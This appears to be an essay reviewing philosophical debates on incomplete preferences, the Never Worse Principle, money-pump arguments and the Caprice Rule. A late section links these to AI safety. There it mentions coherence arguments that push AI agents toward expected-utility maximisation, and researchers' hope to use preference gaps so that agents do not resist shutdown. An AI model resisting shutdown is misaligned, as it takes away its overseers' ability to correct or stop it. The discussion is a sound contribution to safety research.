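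A Prospectist can reply that the certain $17.50 outweighs the reasons for rolling. Doody answers that Prospectism gives some of those reasons no weight. With the amounts used here, his argument compares three options: the Larger box with $16.67, the Regular box with a ticket that has a 5/6 chance of paying $20, and the roll. The ticket and the roll have the same prospect, so Prospectism treats them alike and permits you to choose either over the Larger box with $16.67. But only the roll has the advantage of never being worse than that box and probably being better. If this advantage can never affect what you may choose, Doody argues, it doesn't count as a reason under Prospectism.

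Francis and Gustafsson would say that once you have counted the money and the attractions of each holiday, the fact that you would prefer one outcome overall adds nothing. They object that principles like Statewise Maximality involve an "overall-ranking fetish", much as Schoenfield accuses her opponents of fetishising expected value. The two sides disagree in large part about whether an overall preference matters beyond the considerations behind it.

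They also think that Doody's reasons for permitting the roll are equally reasons to prefer it. He can't accept that in general, because requiring such preferences leads to the three-gamble cycle. Doody adds that the requirement would apply even if there was almost certainly a gap between the actual outcomes and only a tiny chance of a tiny advantage. Permitting the roll without requiring it avoids both results. It also fits how people treat gaps elsewhere, since you can have good reasons to choose the ski trip without being obliged to.

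### A chain of four options

*Hard Choices Made Harder* turns Pay or Roll into a stronger impossibility result than the one about the original boxes. Doody replaces the Never Worse Principle with the weaker "Never Worse, Likely Better": if an option is never worse than its rival and is more likely than not to be better, rationality doesn't require you to prefer the rival. Hare's objection that you have no reason to take the Regular box doesn't apply here, because you do have a reason to take an option that will probably turn out better.

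Doody then places two more options between paying and rolling.

| | Heads, die on 1 | Heads, die on 2–6 | Tails, die on 1 | Tails, die on 2–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for the Larger box | A+$17.50 | A+$17.50 | B+$17.50 | B+$17.50 |
| Regular box with $17 | B+$17 | B+$17 | A+$17 | A+$17 |
| Regular box with a ticket | B | B+$20.25 | A | A+$20.25 |
| Roll | B | A+$20 | A | B+$20 |

1. Paying for the Larger box gives you 50 cents more than the Regular box with $17, and otherwise the choice is Hare's puzzle again. The two-button argument implies that you must prefer to pay.
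2. The ticket has a 5/6 chance of paying $20.25, which is worth $16.875 on average. You get the same holiday whether you take the ticket or the $17, so you must prefer the $17.
3. If the die landed on 1, the ticket and the roll give you the same thing. Otherwise they give you opposite holidays, and the ticket pays 25 cents more. A version of the two-button argument implies that you must prefer the ticket.

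By Transitivity, you must prefer paying to rolling. Never Worse, Likely Better implies that rationality doesn't require this preference.

Someone who accepts the Never Worse Principle will object to step 1. The chain is a bigger problem for people who agree with Hare about the original boxes but think it is permissible to roll the die, because they have no obvious reason to reject any of the three steps. Doody sees two promising responses. Theorists who evaluate options only by their prospects have to reject Never Worse, Likely Better and explain why it seems right. He thinks those who favour dominance-style principles should reject Transitivity.

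### Negative Dominance

Incomplete preferences also cause trouble where it makes no difference which outcome goes with which state. Lederman's *Of marbles and matchsticks* describes Mira, who values both marbles and matchsticks linearly but has no preference between keeping what she has and trading two of either for four of the other. She is offered a coin toss that trades two of her marbles for four matchsticks on heads, and two of her matchsticks for four marbles on tails. As with the fruit lotteries, Independence requires her to prefer the toss, which on average gains her one marble and one matchstick, but Negative Dominance forbids it because she prefers neither result to what she has.

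Lederman defends Negative Dominance by asking what could explain a preference for the toss. When Mira is offered both trades openly, she can't decide. She doesn't care about coin tosses for their own sake, so it would be strange if her choice became clear once a coin was going to pick the trade for her.

Francis and Gustafsson think such a preference can make sense. They imagine a job offer with $160,000 a year and 35 days of holiday. The alternative is a gamble with an even chance of $100,000 and 55 days or $200,000 and 5 days. On average the gamble gives $150,000 and 30 days, which is worse in both respects. You might therefore prefer the job offer to the gamble even if you don't prefer it to either of the gamble's possible packages, which violates Negative Dominance.

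Mira's problem differs from opaque sweetening because swapping heads and tails leaves her with the same two trades, neither of which she prefers to what she has. In Hare's puzzle, swapping the Larger box's contents between heads and tails would make it better than the Regular box in both states. Negative Dominance does not rule out preferring the Larger box, since that box might contain the ski trip with $20, which you prefer to the plain ski trip that the Regular box might contain. You can therefore accept Negative Dominance and still hold that rationality requires the Larger box.

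Lederman also uses Mira to argue directly against the Never Worse Principle, with two gambles that each involve only one good.

| | Heads (1/2) | Tails (1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| Matchstick gamble | lose 4 matchsticks | gain 4 matchsticks |
| Marble gamble | lose 2 marbles | gain 4 marbles |

The matchstick gamble is worth nothing on average, so Mira should be indifferent between it and no change. The marble gamble is worth one marble on average, so she should prefer it to no change. Lederman concludes that she should prefer the marble gamble to the matchstick gamble. But she plausibly doesn't prefer its result on either heads or tails. On heads, it leaves her with four more matchsticks and two fewer marbles than the matchstick gamble would, and she has no preference about that trade. On tails, it leaves her with four more marbles and four fewer matchsticks, which is a worse trade than the one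 she already doesn't prefer. The Never Worse Principle therefore implies that she need not prefer the marble gamble.

Lederman considers this a strong argument against the principle. But his conclusion depends on comparing each gamble with no change and then combining the results, which applies Sensitivity to Sweetening. Someone who follows Doody can accept Mira's attitude to each gamble but refuse to combine the two comparisons, so the example is another case where the Never Worse Principle conflicts with a form of transitivity.

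Hare's deferentialism, the most developed theory that satisfies the Never Worse Principle, has a worse problem. Lederman shows that it permits Mira to turn down a coin toss in which she would either win a hundred matchsticks or lose one. Mira can rank all of these outcomes, and the verdict doesn't depend on transitivity. Defenders of the principle who give up Transitivity can at least keep ordinary reasoning about gains and losses of a single good.

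### Doing without gaps

None of these conflicts arises if rational preferences are always complete. Lederman calls this response the "nuclear option". A milder proposal treats apparent gaps as cases where it is indeterminate which option is better. Schoenfield doubts that this would help. In her charity example, you would still be certain that neither direction was determinately better, and the rule she opposes would still require you to drive east. Full completeness would require exact exchange rates between very different goods. Schoenfield finds it implausible that there is a precise number of rabbits' lives worth sacrificing to eliminate the common cold.

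Doody considers the view that people should resolve their ambivalence before expecting advice from decision theory. He doubts that anyone could resolve all of it. He also doubts that they should, because ambivalence may be the fitting response if the values themselves are indeterminate.

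## Money pumps and coherence arguments

Doody argues that the money pump argument for Transitivity is more serious than the one for Completeness. This answers a possible defense of the Never Worse Principle. An agent with incomplete preferences is already open to a money pump, so a defender of the principle might dismiss exposure to another one if that were the only objection to giving up Transitivity.

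### Two pumps side by side

The money pump against preference gaps needs only the two holidays. You hold the ski trip with $20, and someone offers to swap it for the beach trip. You have no preference between the two, so you may accept. They then offer to swap the beach trip for the plain ski trip, and again you may accept, which leaves you with the trip you started with but without the $20.

The money pump against intransitivity uses the three options from the button example: X (push both, plus $20), Y (push only "A", plus $10) and Z (push neither). You should prefer X to Y and Y to Z, in each case by an average of $10, but the Never Worse Principle lets you have no preference between X and Z. All the trading happens before you learn how the coin landed.

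| | Pump against gaps | Pump against intransitivity |
|---|---|---|
| You start with | A+$20 | X |
| First swap | for B (optional) | for Z (optional) |
| Second swap | for A (optional) | pay $1 for Y (required) |
| Third swap | none | pay $1 for X (required) |
| You end with | A | X minus $2 |

Your preferences require you to pay both fees because each swap is still worth an average of $9 to you after the fee. The trader could charge almost $10 each time.

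One way to reconstruct Doody's comparison is to count the swaps you could have refused. You could have refused either swap in the pump against gaps, but only the first in the other pump, because once you hold Z, you prefer to make each later swap.

Doody draws a related distinction in *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, though there he is discussing cyclic preferences. A principle that requires cyclic choices forces you into a loss, but he considers it much less serious if a principle only permits them and so fails to keep you out of a loss, because you can still turn down any of the trades. The pump with X, Y and Z falls between these cases, since it combines an optional swap with two required ones.

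Some philosophers think that even an optional loss is irrational. Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, discusses a puzzle that he takes from Brian Hedden. One box holds tickets for a safari and another holds tickets for a scuba holiday, and you can't rank the two. On Monday you put $50 in whichever box you like, and on Tuesday you choose a box. The $50 doesn't settle the choice between the holidays, so on Tuesday it seems you may take the box without the money. But then you could have had the same holiday with $50. Bradley identifies three claims that can't all be true:

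- Preferences can have gaps.
- You may choose an option if you prefer nothing else on offer to it.
- It is irrational to take the box without the money.

Bradley rejects the second claim and counts Doody among those who reject the third. If taking the box without the money isn't irrational, the money pump against preference gaps doesn't reveal any irrationality either. That would help explain why Doody thinks this pump is less serious.

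### Seeing the offers coming

So far, you have considered each offer as if it were the last. According to what Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, calls the foresight response, an agent with intransitive preferences may see the exploitation coming and refuse to trade at all. Suppose you know the whole series of offers in the second pump and reason backwards from the end:

1. At the last offer, you would hold Y minus $1, and you would pay another dollar for X.
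2. At the middle offer, you know that paying for Y will lead you to X minus $2. So your real choice is between Z and X minus $2. There is a gap between these, because $2 is too little to settle how the trips compare, and you may refuse to pay.
3. At the first offer, you know that giving up X will leave you with either Z or X minus $2. You have no preference between X and Z, and you prefer X to X minus $2.

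This has the same structure as the pump against gaps, with X in place of the ski trip with $20, Z in place of the beach trip, and X minus $2 in place of the plain ski trip. In either pump, you lose money only if you accept two swaps that you could have refused. So for an agent with foresight, counting optional swaps no longer shows that the second pump is worse.

Foresight doesn't protect an agent with cyclic preferences. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Gustafsson describes a pump that works even if the agent reasons backwards from the last offer. Suppose you prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. You hold X, and someone offers to swap it for X minus $1. If you refuse, they offer Y for X, and if you refuse that, they offer Z for X. You would accept the last offer, because you prefer Z to X. So at the second offer you would take Y, which you prefer to Z, and at the first you would take X minus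 $1, which you prefer to Y. You therefore lose a dollar, though you could have kept X by refusing every offer.

If your preferences have a gap between X and Z, this pump fails. You may keep X at the last offer, and if you expect to, you have no reason to accept either earlier offer.

Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, points out that the classic pump covers only cycles and so doesn't establish Transitivity in general. If you prefer X to Y and Y to Z but are indifferent between X and Z, you can still derive a cycle. Gustafsson assumes that making one of two options slightly worse always breaks an indifference between them, so you would prefer Z to X minus $1. You also prefer X minus $1 to Y, and Y to Z, which completes the cycle. This method doesn't work on the preferences that the Never Worse Principle produces, because a gap between X and Z can survive a loss of $1.

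Mongin also discusses an earlier extension by Gustafsson, which replaces the options with lotteries over them and ranks the lotteries by a dominance principle. With X, Y and Z, the lotteries could look like this:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | X | Y | Z |
| Lottery 2 | Y | Z | X |
| Lottery 3 | Z | X | Y |

If you were indifferent between X and Z, lottery 1 would weakly dominate lottery 2, 2 would weakly dominate 3, and 3 would weakly dominate 1. If you instead have a preferential gap between X and Z, weak dominance doesn't rank these lotteries. You would get a cycle only under a stronger rule such as Strong Competitiveness, which Doody rejects.

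The two pumps still differ if the offers come as a surprise. Someone who has swapped X for Z has to pay for Y and then for X, whereas someone caught in the pump against gaps could refuse at any point. But a loss you couldn't foresee is less clearly a sign of irrationality. Gustafsson's principle against paying for what you could have kept applies only if you know which offers you face. Bradley also doubts that agents must make coherent choices over time when they don't know what options they will have later, though he reports that Martin Peterson disagrees.

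### From an optional loss to Completeness

Gustafsson thinks the pump against gaps can be turned into an argument for Completeness even though nothing in it forces you to lose. In his version you hold A and can swap it for B, and then swap B for A−, a slightly worse version of A. He grants that this is a poor way to exploit anyone, because you might stop at B, and the exploiter would then have traded B for A and made nothing. His argument is that you were irrational to accept the first swap:

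1. It is irrational to make both swaps, because you knowingly end up with A− when you could have kept A for free.
2. If a sequence of choices is irrational, and your beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one choice in the sequence is irrational.
3. The second choice isn't irrational. By then you can no longer have A, you have no preference between B and A−, and what you gave up earlier shouldn't affect what you choose now.
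4. So if you make both swaps, the first one is irrational.
5. Whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what you in fact do afterwards. So the first swap is irrational even if you would have stopped at B.

Gustafsson uses this result in his argument for Completeness. On its own it doesn't rule out gaps, since an agent with gaps can comply by keeping A. The same reasoning implies that an agent should keep X in the pump against intransitivity, so it doesn't distinguish the two pumps either.

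The argument for Completeness needs further assumptions. One is that gaps are symmetrical: if you can make one option slightly worse without closing the gap, you can also make the other slightly worse without closing it. Another, which Gustafsson also uses against cycles, is that there is no such thing as rational luck. If your preferences would force you to violate a requirement of rationality in some possible situation, they are irrational even if you never face it. But the argument against cycles doesn't need steps 2 and 5. Completeness therefore rests on more disputable premises than the ban on cycles, though this doesn't show that the same comparison holds between Completeness and Transitivity where there is no cycle.

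Wlodek Rabinowicz questions step 2. Suppose your preferences have two completions, one that ranks B above A and A above A−, and another that ranks A above A− and A− above B. The first completion favours swapping A for B, and the second favours swapping B for A−. But both rank A above A−, so making both swaps is irrational even though neither swap is irrational on its own. Gustafsson replies that a ban on the whole sequence can't guide you if it rules out no particular choice.

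Suppose you always break ties in favour of the beach and are certain that you would stop at B. The first swap then seems harmless, but because of step 5 the argument still rules it out. Gustafsson answers that the argument includes no assumption about what you expect to do. If it would be irrational to depart from your tie-breaking policy, then step 3 is false, because what you may choose at the second offer depends on more than your preferences among the remaining options. An agent with preference gaps can therefore escape the argument by letting earlier choices constrain later ones.

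### Coherence arguments and the Caprice Rule

The same question arises in a debate about AI agents. According to coherence arguments, an agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility will pursue dominated strategies, which leave it with something worse, by its own preferences, than it could have had. If so, advanced AI agents would be under pressure to become expected-utility maximisers. Some AI safety researchers hope to avoid this, because they want to use gaps in an agent's preferences to stop it from resisting shutdown.

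One reply to coherence arguments is the Caprice Rule, which forbids settling for an option if you prefer something you turned down earlier or something you know you can still get. You can choose arbitrarily among the remaining options.

In the pump against gaps, the Caprice Rule lets you swap the ski trip with $20 for the beach trip. It then forbids you to take the plain ski trip, because you turned down a better version of it, so you keep the beach trip and lose nothing. Swapping only for things you strictly prefer would also avoid the loss, but it can make you miss a gain. Suppose you hold the plain ski trip and can swap it for the beach trip, and then swap the beach trip for the ski trip with $20. Under this policy, you would refuse the beach trip and miss the $20. The second part of the Caprice Rule prevents this if you know about both offers.

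Under the rule, your past choices affect what you may choose now. If you are offered the beach trip or the plain ski trip with no earlier offer, you may take either. But if you have already turned down the ski trip with $20, you may take only the beach trip, even though your preferences are the same. Adam Elga, whose argument Bradley discusses, objects to theories that let the requirements of rationality change while your current preferences stay the same.

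Critics of the rule also say that it makes an agent's preferences more complete over time. Each choice between options the agent doesn't rank restricts its later choices, so the agent looks from the outside as if it has formed a preference. Defenders accept this but point out that the agent's preferences become complete only after it has faced a wide enough range of choices, which may never happen.

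Another argument for completing an agent's preferences in advance is that the agent would gain from it. For example, a short-sighted agent that holds the plain ski trip might refuse the beach trip, unaware that it could then have traded the beach trip for the ski trip with $20. It would do better if its designer had made it prefer the beach trip to the plain ski trip. An agent that follows the Caprice Rule and knows about the offers would gain nothing from this, because it already avoids ending up with the plain ski trip.

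Complete preferences don't always help, even for a short-sighted agent. Suppose the agent must choose between the two plain holidays. In half of cases, choosing the beach leads to an offer of the ski trip with $20, and in the other half, choosing the ski trip leads to an offer of the beach trip with $20. If the agent chooses the ski trip with probability *p*, the chance that it misses a better version of what it chose is ½*p* + ½(1 − *p*) = ½, whatever *p* is. If the first kind of case has a probability of 60%, always choosing the beach reduces that chance to 40%. Completing the agent's preferences therefore helps only if the designer expects some series of offers more than others.

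### What the rule costs an intransitive agent

The Caprice Rule also protects you in the pump with X, Y and Z, as long as you know which swaps you will be offered. You prefer Y minus $1 to Z, and X to Y minus $1, so X is the only result the rule allows, and you refuse the first swap. An agent without cyclic preferences can always find a result the rule allows, because any finite set of options contains at least one to which the agent prefers no other.

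In this case, adding an option you wouldn't choose still has an odd effect. If X and Z were the only options, you might take either. Once Y is added, you won't take Z, because you prefer Y to Z, and you won't take Y, because you prefer X to Y. If your preferences were transitive, you would also prefer X to Z, so you would have rejected Z even without Y.

The main difficulty arises when the offers are unexpected. Suppose you have swapped X for Z and are then offered Y for $1. If you accept and the offers stop there, you end up with something worse than X, which you turned down. If you refuse, you end up with Z, which is worse than the offer you just refused. Either way, you break the Caprice Rule. To avoid ending up with something worse than what you gave up, you would have to refuse a swap you strictly prefer.

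An agent with gaps but transitive preferences never gets into this position. Suppose it has followed the rule so far, so it has turned down nothing better than what it holds, and someone offers it a swap. If it doesn't prefer the new option, it can refuse. If it does, it can accept, because any option better than the new one would, by Transitivity, also be better than what it holds now, and it has turned down no such option. So it can accept every swap it prefers and still avoid settling for something worse than an option it turned down.

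This supports Doody's ranking of the two pumps better than counting optional swaps does, though it too is a reconstruction. An agent with gaps in its preferences can protect itself by choosing carefully when it has no preference, whereas an agent with intransitive preferences may have to act against a preference it does have. The argument will not persuade anyone who thinks that past choices should never matter, or that losses from unforeseen offers are not a sign of irrationality.

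Doody's result also bears on how to extend the Caprice Rule to uncertain offers. Critics often object that real agents seldom know which trades they will be able to make. Defenders reply that an agent can treat possible future offers as part of a lottery. Suppose you hold the plain ski trip and someone offers you the beach trip. There is a 50% chance that you will later be able to swap the beach trip for the ski trip with $20, and you would accept that swap with probability *p*. Taking the beach trip now gives you a ½*p* chance of the ski trip with $20, and otherwise the beach trip. To apply the rule, you have to compare this lottery with the plain ski trip, which requires a theory of how to compare lotteries when there are preferential gaps between their outcomes.

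One formulation of the rule forbids a plan if another available plan does at least as well on every utility function that represents your completions, and better on at least one. If you compare lotteries by their expected utility on each function, as Prospectism does, your preferences stay transitive because you prefer one option to another only when every completion agrees. You would prefer X to Z, refuse the first swap, and be able to follow the backward-looking part of the rule whatever offers came next.

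If Doody is right, an agent that follows the stronger version of the Never Worse Principle can't have this protection, because some surprise offers will make the principle impossible to follow. An agent that follows the weaker version can have the protection, but rationality doesn't require it to. Coherence arguments therefore get less support from the existence of preference gaps than from how an agent with gaps compares lotteries.
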